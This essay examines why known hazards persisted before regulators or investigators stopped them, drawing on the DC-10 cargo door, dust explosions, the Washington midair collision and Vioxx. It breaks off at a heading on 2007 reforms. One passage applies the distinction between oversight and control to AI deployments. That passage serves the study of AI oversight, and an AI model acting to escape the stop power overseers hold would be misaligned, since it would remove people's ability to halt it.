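# Why known technological failures ran for years: oversight that could detect but not stop, and what it means for AI deployments

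## How a warning becomes an order to stop

Regulators, accident investigators, outside inspectors and companies' own safety staff all monitor hazardous technology, but only some of them can order a dangerous activity to stop. The rest must report what they find and wait for someone with more power to act. This difference matters because people often notice a fault years before anyone fixes it, and the harm continues until then.

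In *The Failure of Hindsight*, Toft (1992) wrote that one of the most disturbing features of man-made disasters is that people had often known the cause beforehand and done little or nothing about it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first reports of injury from radiation to 1896, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar warning about CFCs, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, to 1974. Yet the agency also writes in the preface that "we were taken by surprise" by asbestos and CFCs. These statements can both be true only if having a warning is different from knowing about a hazard.

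One explanation for the delay is that the people who saw the fault had no authority to stop it. Another is that they did not believe what they saw, and a third is that the people with authority did not want to use it. Breaking the delay into parts helps to tell these explanations apart.

### The steps and the delay

A warning arises when evidence of a fault reaches at least one person or body able to understand it. Detection comes when someone recognises that the warning shows a real and continuing hazard. Then someone decides to act, and someone with authority gives an order. Authority here means the legal or organisational power to make another party change or stop what it is doing. Last, the order takes effect, which may be months later if a product already sits in a million homes. Four intervals separate these five events, and the total delay is their sum:

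total delay = time to recognise + time to decide + time to order + time to take effect

The first term is the detection interval. The other three together make up the authority interval. Harm then follows roughly as

harm ≈ rate of harm × total delay

In a hypothetical case, a faulty heater injures ten people a month. Detection takes 4 months and the authority interval lasts 36, so 400 people are injured over the 40-month delay. Better monitoring that halves detection time shortens the delay by 2 months and prevents 20 injuries, while a change in the law that halves the authority interval shortens it by 18 months and prevents 180. If the two intervals were swapped, better monitoring would prevent more injuries than the change in the law.

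Adding up the intervals is misleading when they depend on each other. Suppose better monitoring also gives the regulator the proof it was waiting for, cutting the authority interval from 36 months to 24. The monitoring then saves 14 months instead of 2, so counting only the faster detection would badly undervalue it. The rate of harm also usually changes over time. It rises if sales are growing, which makes the last months of delay the most damaging, and it falls if the regulator puts a warning on the box, even though the product is still being sold. Slow diseases also continue to cause harm after the order to stop. The European Environment Agency describes decades-long "pipelines" of consequences from asbestos and CFCs. For hazards of that kind, the multiplication counts exposures but not the deaths that follow later.

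Public health officials already measure delay in this way. Their 7-1-7 target allows 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the authorities and 7 days to complete a set of early response actions. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Officials met the detection target in 54% of them, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%. Detection took a median of 6 days, and the longest took 157. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* assesses 1,435 events in Thailand from 2024 and 2025. Officials there met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%, but met all three in only half. That is roughly what we would expect if the three steps failed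 independently (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 is 0.52). For the diseases classed as dangerous, detection was the step most often late. Thai officials detected only 71% of these events on time, but notified the authorities on time in 95% and responded on time in 99%.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time was 8 years from launch to the first reported adverse reaction, and 6 years from that report to the first withdrawal in any country. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 and 3 years. The thalidomide disaster of 1961 had led many countries to set up drug monitoring agencies (*Drug safety*, a commentary on the study). Withdrawal did not follow any faster when the first report came sooner. *Delays in the post-marketing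 withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covered 95 drugs withdrawn in connection with deaths. Of 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death and 38 stayed on the market for more than two years after it. That interval did not consistently improve over six decades.

An unknown share of those 6 years was honest doubt about whether the drug was to blame, so they should not all be counted as authority interval. A doctor's published report of one sick patient is a warning but not yet detection, because the patient may have fallen ill for some other reason. Case reports of this kind were the best evidence anyone had in 71% of the 462 withdrawals, and Onakpoya and colleagues blame the difficulty of establishing cause as well as uneven enforcement. They also note that more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years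 of the first report, against just over half in the whole set. Some of that gain may be an artefact, since a recently launched drug can enter a list of withdrawals only if it was withdrawn quickly. The drug record still supports the narrower claim that hearing about a problem earlier does not by itself bring the stop forward.

### The ladder of authority

Powers to act on a warning differ in strength, and they form a rough ladder.

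| Power | What the overseer can do | Example from medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Publish findings that nobody has to follow | An expert panel suggests a stronger warning |
| Demand information | Make the operator hand over data or study a problem | A regulator requires changes to a company's safety study |
| Require a remedy | Make the operator change the product or its use | A regulator adds a group of patients who must not take the drug |
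| Suspend at once | Halt the activity while the inquiry goes on | A regulator suspends the licence |
| Withdraw permanently | End the activity | A regulator revokes the licence |

Apart from the expert panel, the examples follow the options for drug regulators that Onakpoya and colleagues listed in 2015. They add that regulators can use several at once. Escalation, meaning a move to a stronger measure or to a person with more power, can skip steps. A law or a cautious habit can force it to go one step at a time, and each extra step adds to the delay. Two regulators can also respond to the same evidence with measures of different strength. When the diabetes drug troglitazone caused deaths from liver damage, it was withdrawn from the British market, while the American response at that point was a new label recommending closer liver monitoring.

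A body that can only make recommendations, such as an investigator whose findings nobody has to act on, is on the lowest step however good its evidence. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems between oversight, which is mostly watching, reviewing and detecting, and control, which it defines, citing the literature on company boards, as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Someone who can read every log but can't switch anything off has oversight without control, and can describe an accident but not stop it. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent a failure needs control behind it.

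How long the authority interval lasts also depends on the terms on which an overseer holds its powers:

- The burden of proof fixes who must prove what before action. A regulator may have to show that a heater is dangerous, or the maker may have to show that it is safe.
- A trigger is the stated evidence or event that permits or requires action, for instance a rule that three fires in a year oblige the regulator to open an inquiry.
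- A remit is the set of firms, products and events over which a body has legal power. An inspector of factories cannot close a hospital.
- Interim stop power lets an overseer halt an activity at once, before anyone has proved the cause and while any appeal goes on. Sales stop on Monday and the hearing is in the spring.

Unlike the others, interim stop power can end the injuries before the proof is complete. Suppose the regulator in the heater example can suspend sales and use one month after detection. The proof takes as long as before, but the injuries end in month 5, at 50 instead of 400. If the heater turns out to be safe, though, its makers and owners have lost 35 months of a useful product. This is a false alarm, meaning a stop or restriction on something that later proves safe enough to have continued. The burden of proof determines who bears the harm from waiting. It falls on users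 if the regulator must first prove danger, and on the maker and anyone who needed the heat if the maker must first prove safety.

### Why warnings fail even where someone has authority

Three bodies of work explain long delays without leaning mainly on missing powers.

The earliest account is by Barry Turner, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, who published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. Turner found a common sequence in public inquiries, which the retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out. It starts from a notionally normal state in which people share beliefs about the hazards and take matching precautions. During an "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. A precipitating event then exposes the gap between beliefs and reality, the disaster begins, rescuers improvise, and afterwards inquiries and their recommendations adjust what everyone believes.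 Turner gave several reasons why people miss the earlier events. They hold rigid beliefs, attend to a decoy problem that hides the larger one, dismiss complaints from outsiders, and are reluctant to fear the worst. Information also gets lost in complicated organisations. Old safety rules fall out of step with practice, so violations pass unremarked.

Turner counted discrepant events as part of incubation only if people failed to perceive them or misperceived them. If people recognised a warning but responded to it badly, he thought the result was more likely to be an ordinary accident. This definition largely limits his theory to the detection interval, so it is less useful for understanding an engineer who knows what is wrong and cannot stop it. Turner also saw that power affects detection, and wrote that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise. People may never see a complaint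 from someone of low standing as a warning, and the detection interval is then long for a reason that has much to do with authority.

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, described a different failure, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the flight that destroyed it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains the term as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organisation. Vaughan's *Theorizing disaster* (2004) sets out how this happened at NASA. Engineers found damage to the rubber-like seals in the booster rockets after a flight and treated it as a signal of potential danger. After analysing the damage, they reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next mission succeeded, which made the decision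 a precedent, and the sequence repeated with more damage. The signals were also hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because flights without damage followed a fix, others seemed weak, because the cause looked unlikely to recur, and damage became routine once it was frequent.

Vaughan argues that nobody outside the group intervened because the organisation's layout, rather than any individual's concealment, hid how serious the problem was. She calls this structural secrecy. Thick packages of engineering charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. NASA's safety regulators heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious. On her account, the people with the authority to intervene didn't use it because they believed that flying was safe. Several times, the engineers recognised a possible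 danger and then reasoned themselves out of that judgement. The delay sum has no term for this, because it assumes that a hazard, once recognised, stays recognised.

The third account puts most weight on political will. The preface to the 2001 volume, for which the European Environment Agency commissioned histories of fourteen hazards, suggests that a lack of political will to reduce hazards seems to have mattered even more than the availability of trusted information. The proposed reason is that the costs of prevention are tangible, arrive soon and fall on known parties, while the harm from doing nothing is vaguer, comes later and falls on people nobody can yet name. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) adds opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments of the day, businesses that manufactured doubt about the science, and institutions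 that favour the status quo. Its remedy is precaution, which means acting on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for full proof.

This explains how someone with both the knowledge and the power to act can still wait, which neither Turner nor Vaughan set out to explain. But the ranking of will above information is an impression from fourteen cases, and the preface where it appears, signed by the agency's executive director, qualifies it with "seems". The account also overlaps with the one about missing authority. A parliament's decision not to let its inspectors close a plant can be described both as the parliament's lack of will and as the inspectors' lack of authority.

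### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Readers of these histories know how they end, and this changes how the warnings look. Turner cautioned against using that knowledge to judge decision-makers too harshly. Vaughan gives an unusually clear example. In 1985 an engineer at a NASA contractor wrote a memo that warned of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the booster seals. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster read this as a desperate alarm. But inside NASA "catastrophe" was an official category for the consequences of a part's failure, and over 700 of the shuttle's 60,000 parts were in the same category as the boosters. Commission members were also shocked to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on the boosters' engineering charts, the only charts they had looked at. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other components throughout the programme. A warning that looked like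 many others is much weaker evidence that NASA should have known than one that stood out, whatever happened afterwards.

Studying only the failures creates a separate problem. *Barry Turner* quotes Charles Perrow, the American sociologist known for his theory of "normal accidents", complaining that investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 products each draw an alarming early report and 10 of them prove dangerous. A historian who studies those 10 will find an ignored early warning in every case, and may conclude that regulators should act on all such warnings. That history leaves out the other 90 products, which had equally alarming reports but did not prove dangerous.

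The literature on delay relies on selected cases throughout. The European Environment Agency acknowledged in 2013 that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action, and it added an analysis of false alarms partly to fill the gap. The 462 withdrawn drugs are also a selected group. Onakpoya and colleagues cite figures indicating that fewer than 2% of the drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. We cannot tell from their data how many drugs drew similar reports and stayed on sale, rightly or wrongly. A run of disasters in which the overseer lacked power is therefore poor evidence that the lack of power caused the delay. Testing that claim requires comparing these cases with ones where overseers had the power but waited, and ones where they used it quickly, including those where they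 turned out to be wrong.

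## Investigators who could only recommend

Accident investigators often find hazards they have no power to stop, and governments deliberately set them up without that power. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why aircraft crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, writes the rules and runs air traffic control. The FAA can ground an aeroplane or close a route, but the NTSB can do neither.

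Investigators are kept separate from regulators mainly because a regulator has a stake in its own past approvals. If the FAA investigated the failure of a door it had certified, it would be judging its own work. The NTSB began as part of the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA, until Congress separated it from the department under the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974.

Investigators also need people to talk to them. The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) explains that the Board does not assign blame, and that the law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. A mechanic who admits to a shortcut therefore has less to fear from the Board than from a regulator who could take away a licence. But witnesses also fear their employers. Jennifer Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress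 as the Board's chairwoman, describes air traffic staff who would speak to investigators only because they had retired or soon would.

In exchange, the Board gives up the power to make anyone act on its findings. When the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations after a collision over Washington, its letter ended with "We would appreciate a response within 90 days". Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to reply, but allows it to refuse the recommendations if it gives reasons.

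### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10, a new wide-bodied jet, took off from Detroit and lost its rear cargo door near Windsor, Ontario. The cabin and the hold below it were both pressurized, so the floor between them normally had to support only the weight of people, seats and fittings. When the air rushed out of the hold, the pressure in the cabin pushed part of the floor down, damaging the cables that ran through it to the tail and the rear engine. The crew landed safely. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on the aircraft's history, attributes this to the pilot's skill and a very light load.

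Latches held the door shut, and lock pins kept the latches from slipping open. If the pins were out of place, a small vent door should have stayed open and prevented the aircraft from pressurising. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) describes tests at the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in which about 120 pounds of force on the handle closed the vent door with the pins still out of place. Part of the mechanism bent under the force, and the Board thought it had probably also tripped the switch that signalled to the pilots that the door was safe.

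The Board detected the problem quickly, adopting two recommendations 11 days after the accident and publishing them on 6 July. It asked the FAA to require a lock that physically could not appear closed unless the pins were fully engaged. It also asked for vents between the cabin and the hold, to reduce the load on the floor if the hold suddenly lost pressure for any reason.

The FAA's western office had begun work on an airworthiness directive, an order with the force of law that can ground an aircraft until its owner complies. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the FAA's administrator stopped this work after speaking to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. They agreed that the company would address the door problem through service bulletins, which recommend changes but do not require them. This became known as the "gentleman's agreement". *DC-10 Case*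 attributes it to the FAA's dual duty to keep aviation safe and to promote the industry, since a public directive would have helped McDonnell Douglas's rival, Lockheed, though this motive is less well established than the agreement itself.

One bulletin suggested a one-inch viewing port so that a baggage handler could check a lock pin. The door was 15 feet above the ground, so the handler might need a ladder, and a torch at night. Another bulletin suggested a support plate that would stop anyone from forcing the handle shut, but McDonnell Douglas did not mark that bulletin as an alert.

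Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors, thought these fixes were inadequate. In a memo dated 27 June 1972, he told his managers that a door had blown off in a ground test in 1970 and that cargo doors would come open again over the next 20 years. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes him: "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane." Convair did not pass the memo on. *DC-10 Case* points to a contract clause under which Convair might have had to pay for changes it requested so late. Design News reports that managers assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew of the problems.

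The memo has become a standard case in engineering ethics, but sending it on might have changed little, because the FAA was less short of information than of willingness to issue an order. The FAA already knew about the 1970 test failure, as Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported, and nine days after Applegate wrote the memo, the NTSB published its own warning about the floor.

The Board wrote again in February 1973, suggesting partial venting if full venting was not possible. That October, McDonnell Douglas issued a bulletin for a redesigned lock that the Board later judged good enough to meet its first recommendation, but fitting the lock remained optional.

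On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London and lost the same door at about the same height. This time the floor was heavily loaded and collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people aboard died. *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), the French inquiry's findings in English, states that the risks had been evident since Windsor but "no efficacious corrective action had followed".

Three days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to carry out the 1972 bulletins and to have a crew member check every cargo door before each flight. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) calls this order the FAA's first mandatory action on the door. The order came 20 months after the original recommendations. The Board complained that it still did not require a lock that was impossible to close wrongly, and noted that the pins were hard to see through the viewing port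 even with a torch. A further directive, FAA (1974), gave airlines until 1 December to make more changes to the doors.

Whether a binding order in 1972 would have saved the Paris flight depends on what the order required. An early directive would probably have covered the same bulletins that the FAA made compulsory in 1974. The aircraft that crashed had left the factory with records showing that work as complete, although nobody had fitted the support plate. Critics cited in *DC-10 Case* believe that people would have taken a directive more seriously. Perhaps they would have, but someone could still have falsely recorded the work as complete.

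The NTSB's own proposals would have done more, because a vent in the floor works whether or not a mechanic has fitted a plate or a baggage handler has looked through a small window. We can't be sure that venting would have kept this floor intact, since the Board claimed only that partial venting could prevent a complete collapse. Still, the strongest argument for giving the Board more power in 1972 is that its proposed remedy was better as well as faster.

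### Combustible dust

The Chemical Safety Board similarly investigates chemical accidents in American industry and makes recommendations, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces workplace safety rules.

Sugar, flour, plastic and many metals can explode when they hang in the air as fine dust. A small first blast often shakes more dust off beams and ledges, which fuels a larger second one. After three dust explosions killed 14 workers in 2003, the Board reviewed the years 1980 to 2005 and found 281 dust fires and explosions, which had killed 119 people. In November 2006 it asked OSHA to write a combustible dust standard for general industry. OSHA already had a model in its 1987 standard for grain handling.

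OSHA started a programme of targeted inspections instead. In February 2008 sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, and killed 14 people. The Board blamed poor equipment design, maintenance and housekeeping, all of which a dust standard could have covered.

However, only 15 months separated the recommendation from the explosion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard. Even if OSHA had agreed at once, the standard would almost certainly have come too late for Imperial Sugar. Giving investigators the power to make OSHA start writing a rule would not have closed the refinery or cleaned its beams. By contrast, in the DC-10 case the regulator could issue a binding order within days.

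The delay after 2008 is harder to excuse. OSHA formally began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it from its agenda in 2017, and general industry still has no dedicated dust standard in 2026. OSHA had some reason to hesitate, because such a rule would cover very different workplaces and the deaths in the Board's study averaged fewer than five a year. But the Board could not make OSHA either accept that the risk justified a rule or defend the view that it didn't. The Board's own position has also weakened, because the White House's fiscal 2026 budget proposal asked Congress to close it.

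### The Washington midair collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying Route 4, which the FAA had charted along the river's east bank, and the jet was about to land on runway 33.

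The route crossed under the approach to the runway. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter over the riverbank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. The gap shrank if the helicopter drifted out over the water or the airliner came in low. On the night of the crash, the helicopter was above its limit, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying below the limit kept them clear of airliners. The FAA had not designed the routes to ensure that separation and relied largely on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

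Tower controllers had seen the danger years earlier. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport, and it recommended moving the route again in later years. Homendy told Congress that members recalled getting no explanation from senior managers for not adopting the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for ground movements. The controllers knew the traffic well, but their group was informal and had no authority over the chart.

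The FAA's own data also contained warnings. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. Many of these events may have been routine, since controllers regularly let helicopter pilots keep their own distance by sight. The stronger evidence is the 85 events, about two a month, in which the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

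Before the crash, the FAA did not use its radar records to track such encounters. An automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classed none of them as a near midair collision. FAA orders required a yearly review of helicopter charts, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington. So the organisation that could close the route had not recognised how dangerous it was, even though some of its employees had. Anyone with the chart and the angle of the approach could have calculated the 75-foot gap without traffic data.

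After two air tour planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require equipment on air tour aircraft in busy areas that would receive other aircraft's broadcast positions and alert the pilots. It repeated the request in October 2023. The FAA replied in November 2024, two months before the Washington crash, that existing requirements were adequate. The Board later estimated that such a system could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the Washington collision, 40 seconds earlier than the alert they received. But the Alaska recommendations covered air tours, so accepting them would not by itself have put the equipment on a scheduled airliner. As far as the Board's account shows, before the crash it had not asked for Route 4 to be closed.

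In January 2026 the NTSB published its findings on the cause in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. It listed first the FAA's placement of the route near a runway approach and its failure to review routes and data and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also faulted the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew, the tower team's workload and performance, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter error. It named the FAA's failure to implement earlier NTSB recommendations as a contributing factor.

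The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the crash. On 11 March the NTSB published an urgent recommendation to ban flights on that part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from it in the opposite direction. On 14 March the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts, 44 days after the collision and more than 11 years after the near miss that prompted the controllers' first proposal. No new law had given the FAA this power in the meantime. The controllers had no authority to change the route themselves, and the change was delayed for years because the managers above them had that authority and did not use it.

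### What recommendations achieve, and whether they should bind

Advice failed in all three cases, so they make investigators without powers look ineffective. But the NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. If that is right, regulators and companies usually do what the Board asks without being ordered to.

The share is less reassuring as a measure of delay, because it counts a recommendation the FAA adopts in a month the same as one it adopts after a second crash. It also gives a minor change in training the same weight as a new cargo door. And investigators who want their advice adopted may avoid recommending changes they expect a regulator to refuse. A better measure would be the time from recommendation to completed action, grouped by how many lives were at stake.

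Part of the Board's influence comes from publicity. Homendy (2026) noted in *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision* that the Board's meeting on the crash was open to the public under the Government in the Sunshine Act. Such publicity means that regulators have to explain a refusal to reporters, bereaved families and Congress. The FAA had turned down wider use of the alerting equipment in November 2024, but at the Board's public hearing the following summer, a senior FAA official said the agency supported requiring it in new aircraft and in busy airspace. The crash itself was no doubt much of the reason for the change.

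Publicity is a weak substitute for power because it is strongest after people have died. The Board's 1972 recommendations on the DC-10 were public immediately, but nobody had died at Windsor and the FAA could choose not to act on them. Congress held the hearings recorded in the House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee's *Review of procedures and policies of FAA and NTSB* (1974) only after the Paris crash.

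One response would be to let investigators issue orders themselves. The best argument against this is that it would give them a stake in past decisions, which separating them from regulators was meant to avoid. If the NTSB had ordered a particular door lock in 1972 and the lock had later failed, the Board would have had to investigate its own order. Witnesses would also have more reason to call a lawyer before speaking, since an honest answer could lead directly to the grounding of their employer's fleet.

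Someone also has to weigh the drawbacks of a stop and make it work in practice. Police, the Coast Guard and government emergency planners all used Route 4, and the NTSB warned that holding helicopters back could increase risk by adding to controllers' workload. It therefore asked the FAA to find an alternative route as well, which is a job for an organisation that manages airspace. Many recommendations would also work poorly as binding orders. For example, one of the 50 that the NTSB approved after the Washington crash concerns how the FAA grades its control towers, which affects controllers' pay and doesn't need to change immediately.

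These objections are much weaker against a narrow power than a general one. The Board already marks a few recommendations as urgent, and only two of those it issued about the Washington crash were urgent. A law could require the FAA either to carry out an urgent recommendation within days or to publish a signed refusal with its reasons. The FAA would still decide and answer for the result, so the Board would gain no stake in the remedy. Such a law would have made the informal agreement of 1972 much harder to reach, because the administrator would have had to defend it publicly while the damaged DC-10 was still in the news. The law would not have helped the Washington controllers, because their proposals never reached the Board as a recommendation it could mark urgent.

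## Regulators that had to negotiate, prove or wait

The FAA could have grounded the DC-10 in 1972 without the manufacturer's agreement. Many other regulators must first agree terms with the company, gather enough proof to satisfy a court, or wait until the company's appeals are over. American drug, chemicals and mine safety regulators faced such hurdles even though they already knew about the danger.

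### Vioxx and the negotiated label

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis. Older drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces inflammation, while blocking COX-1 is linked to ulcers and bleeding in the gut. Rofecoxib mainly blocked COX-2, so Merck hoped it would relieve pain with less damage to the stomach. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999.

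In March 2000 Merck announced the results of VIGOR, a trial that tested a high dose of rofecoxib against naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck's researchers preferred the second explanation.

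An FDA advisory committee considered the trial in February 2001 and concluded that doctors should know about the result. The FDA and Merck then negotiated a new label, the official prescribing information for doctors, but did not agree on one until April 2002. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, later told the Senate that Merck had rejected several of the agency's proposals and the agency had rejected many of Merck's. "We had to negotiate with the company how the specific language should be worded," she said, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*.

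The House Committee on Government Reform's *Risk and Responsibility* (2005), the record of a hearing on Vioxx, describes some of the disagreements between Merck and the FDA over the drug's label. They disagreed about whether to include a graph of how the risk changed over time, and the final label left it out. The label also stated that the significance of the heart findings was unknown. Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested that Merck had wanted that sentence and the FDA had not. John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, replied that labels often contain such wording when the data do not settle a question. Neither Jenkins nor the other FDA witness who answered questions about the label talks had taken part in them, so the hearing did not establish what the agency had conceded.

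While the talks over Vioxx's label went on, Merck had no duty to include VIGOR in its sales material. After VIGOR, Merck's sales staff showed doctors a card reporting lower death rates from heart disease on Vioxx than on similar painkillers. The card used data from trials before the drug's approval and left out VIGOR. Steven Galson, acting head of the FDA's drug centre, told the committee that this broke no FDA rule, because companies had to include only what was in the approved label.

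Galson said the FDA could stop a company from selling an unsafe drug. It would have had to offer Merck a hearing before withdrawing approval against the company's wishes, though the health secretary could suspend a drug immediately as an "imminent hazard", and had done so in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug. But the FDA could not dictate the wording of a label, and its authority to demand new trials of a drug already on sale was limited and in places unclear. Jenkins said the agency did not seek a new trial in 2001 partly because few arthritis patients would accept a placebo for long. It relied instead on trials that Merck was already running for other uses of the drug.

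One of these was APPROVe, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) describes 2,587 patients assigned to take either 25 mg of the drug or a placebo for three years. Early results showed about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the drug as on the placebo, and Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004. This was more than four years after VIGOR, and the negotiation had taken 14 months of that time.

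#### How early the evidence was good enough

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues argued in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) that Merck and the regulators had enough evidence to act by the end of 2000. They combined 18 randomised trials of rofecoxib in patients with arthritis or back pain, using a cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the combined risk as each trial's results become available. By the end of 2000 the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.30 times the risk on the comparison treatments (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Later trials barely changed the estimate. They also combined 11 observational studies of naproxen, which suggested that it cut heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain the difference between rofecoxib and naproxen in the VIGOR trial.

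Carné and Cruz, two clinical pharmacologists in Barcelona, replied most directly in *Ten lessons to be learned from the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)*. They objected that VIGOR still supplied most of the evidence and that the naproxen explanation remained possible. They also thought it unfair to judge regulators by an analysis done after the withdrawal, since regulators base their decisions on a mixture of laboratory work, case reports and trials.

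The numbers in the meta-analysis partly support them. VIGOR contributed 24 of the 52 heart attacks. The trials pooled before VIGOR showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.86), and adding it lowered the p-value to 0.07. The placebo-controlled trials gave a relative risk of only 1.04, but the confidence interval was so wide (0.34 to 3.12) that very little could be ruled out. Jüni and colleagues found no significant difference between the comparison groups, but with so few heart attacks, their test could easily have missed a real difference.

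Later work made the naproxen explanation much harder to defend. Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 trials that compared rofecoxib with placebo rather than naproxen, HCPLive reported. The trials had 20,152 participants, and some were unpublished. In those completed by December 2000, the rate of death or clot-related events on rofecoxib was 2.18 times the placebo rate, according to HealthDay. The ratio was 1.39 by April 2002 and 1.43 by September 2004. The early estimate was probably too high, but it correctly showed a higher risk on rofecoxib. Merck held these data and could have pooled them at the time.

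#### How many people the drug harmed

*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005), led by the FDA drug safety scientist David Graham, used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California. Among about 1.4 million people who had taken painkillers of this type, the study compared 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly from heart disease with 31,496 similar people who had not. The odds of these events were 1.59 times as high on rofecoxib as on celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug. At rofecoxib doses above 25 mg the ratio was 3.58, but only 18 people in the comparison were taking that much.

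The paper is better known for its estimate that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The method was roughly:

extra cases = years of use × normal rate of heart attacks × (relative risk − 1)

American pharmacies dispensed 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose. Graham and colleagues used a relative risk of 5 for the high dose, from the VIGOR trial, and 2 for the standard dose, from the APPROVe trial. They took normal rates of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year from other studies. Their totals imply about 7.3 million person-years of use, or 25 days per prescription.

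The result depends heavily on the relative risks. With the ratios from the Kaiser study itself, 3.58 and 1.47, the same calculation gives about 48,000 to 77,000 cases. An earlier version of Graham's work put the figure at nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative. Galson dismissed the larger estimate as "irresponsible" and "junk science" when Graham first presented it to the Senate in 2004, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. "Junk science" seems too harsh for a calculation whose inputs anyone can check, but the range should have been wider.

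The negotiation should not be blamed for most of the heart attacks. According to *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004), the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. If Graham is right, the same label in March 2001 would have prevented few heart attacks, although a blunter warning might have done more. The decision to stop sales was delayed longer, and on that the FDA was following its advisers, who in 2001 thought the drug's benefits still justified keeping it on the market.

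#### What Congress changed in 2007

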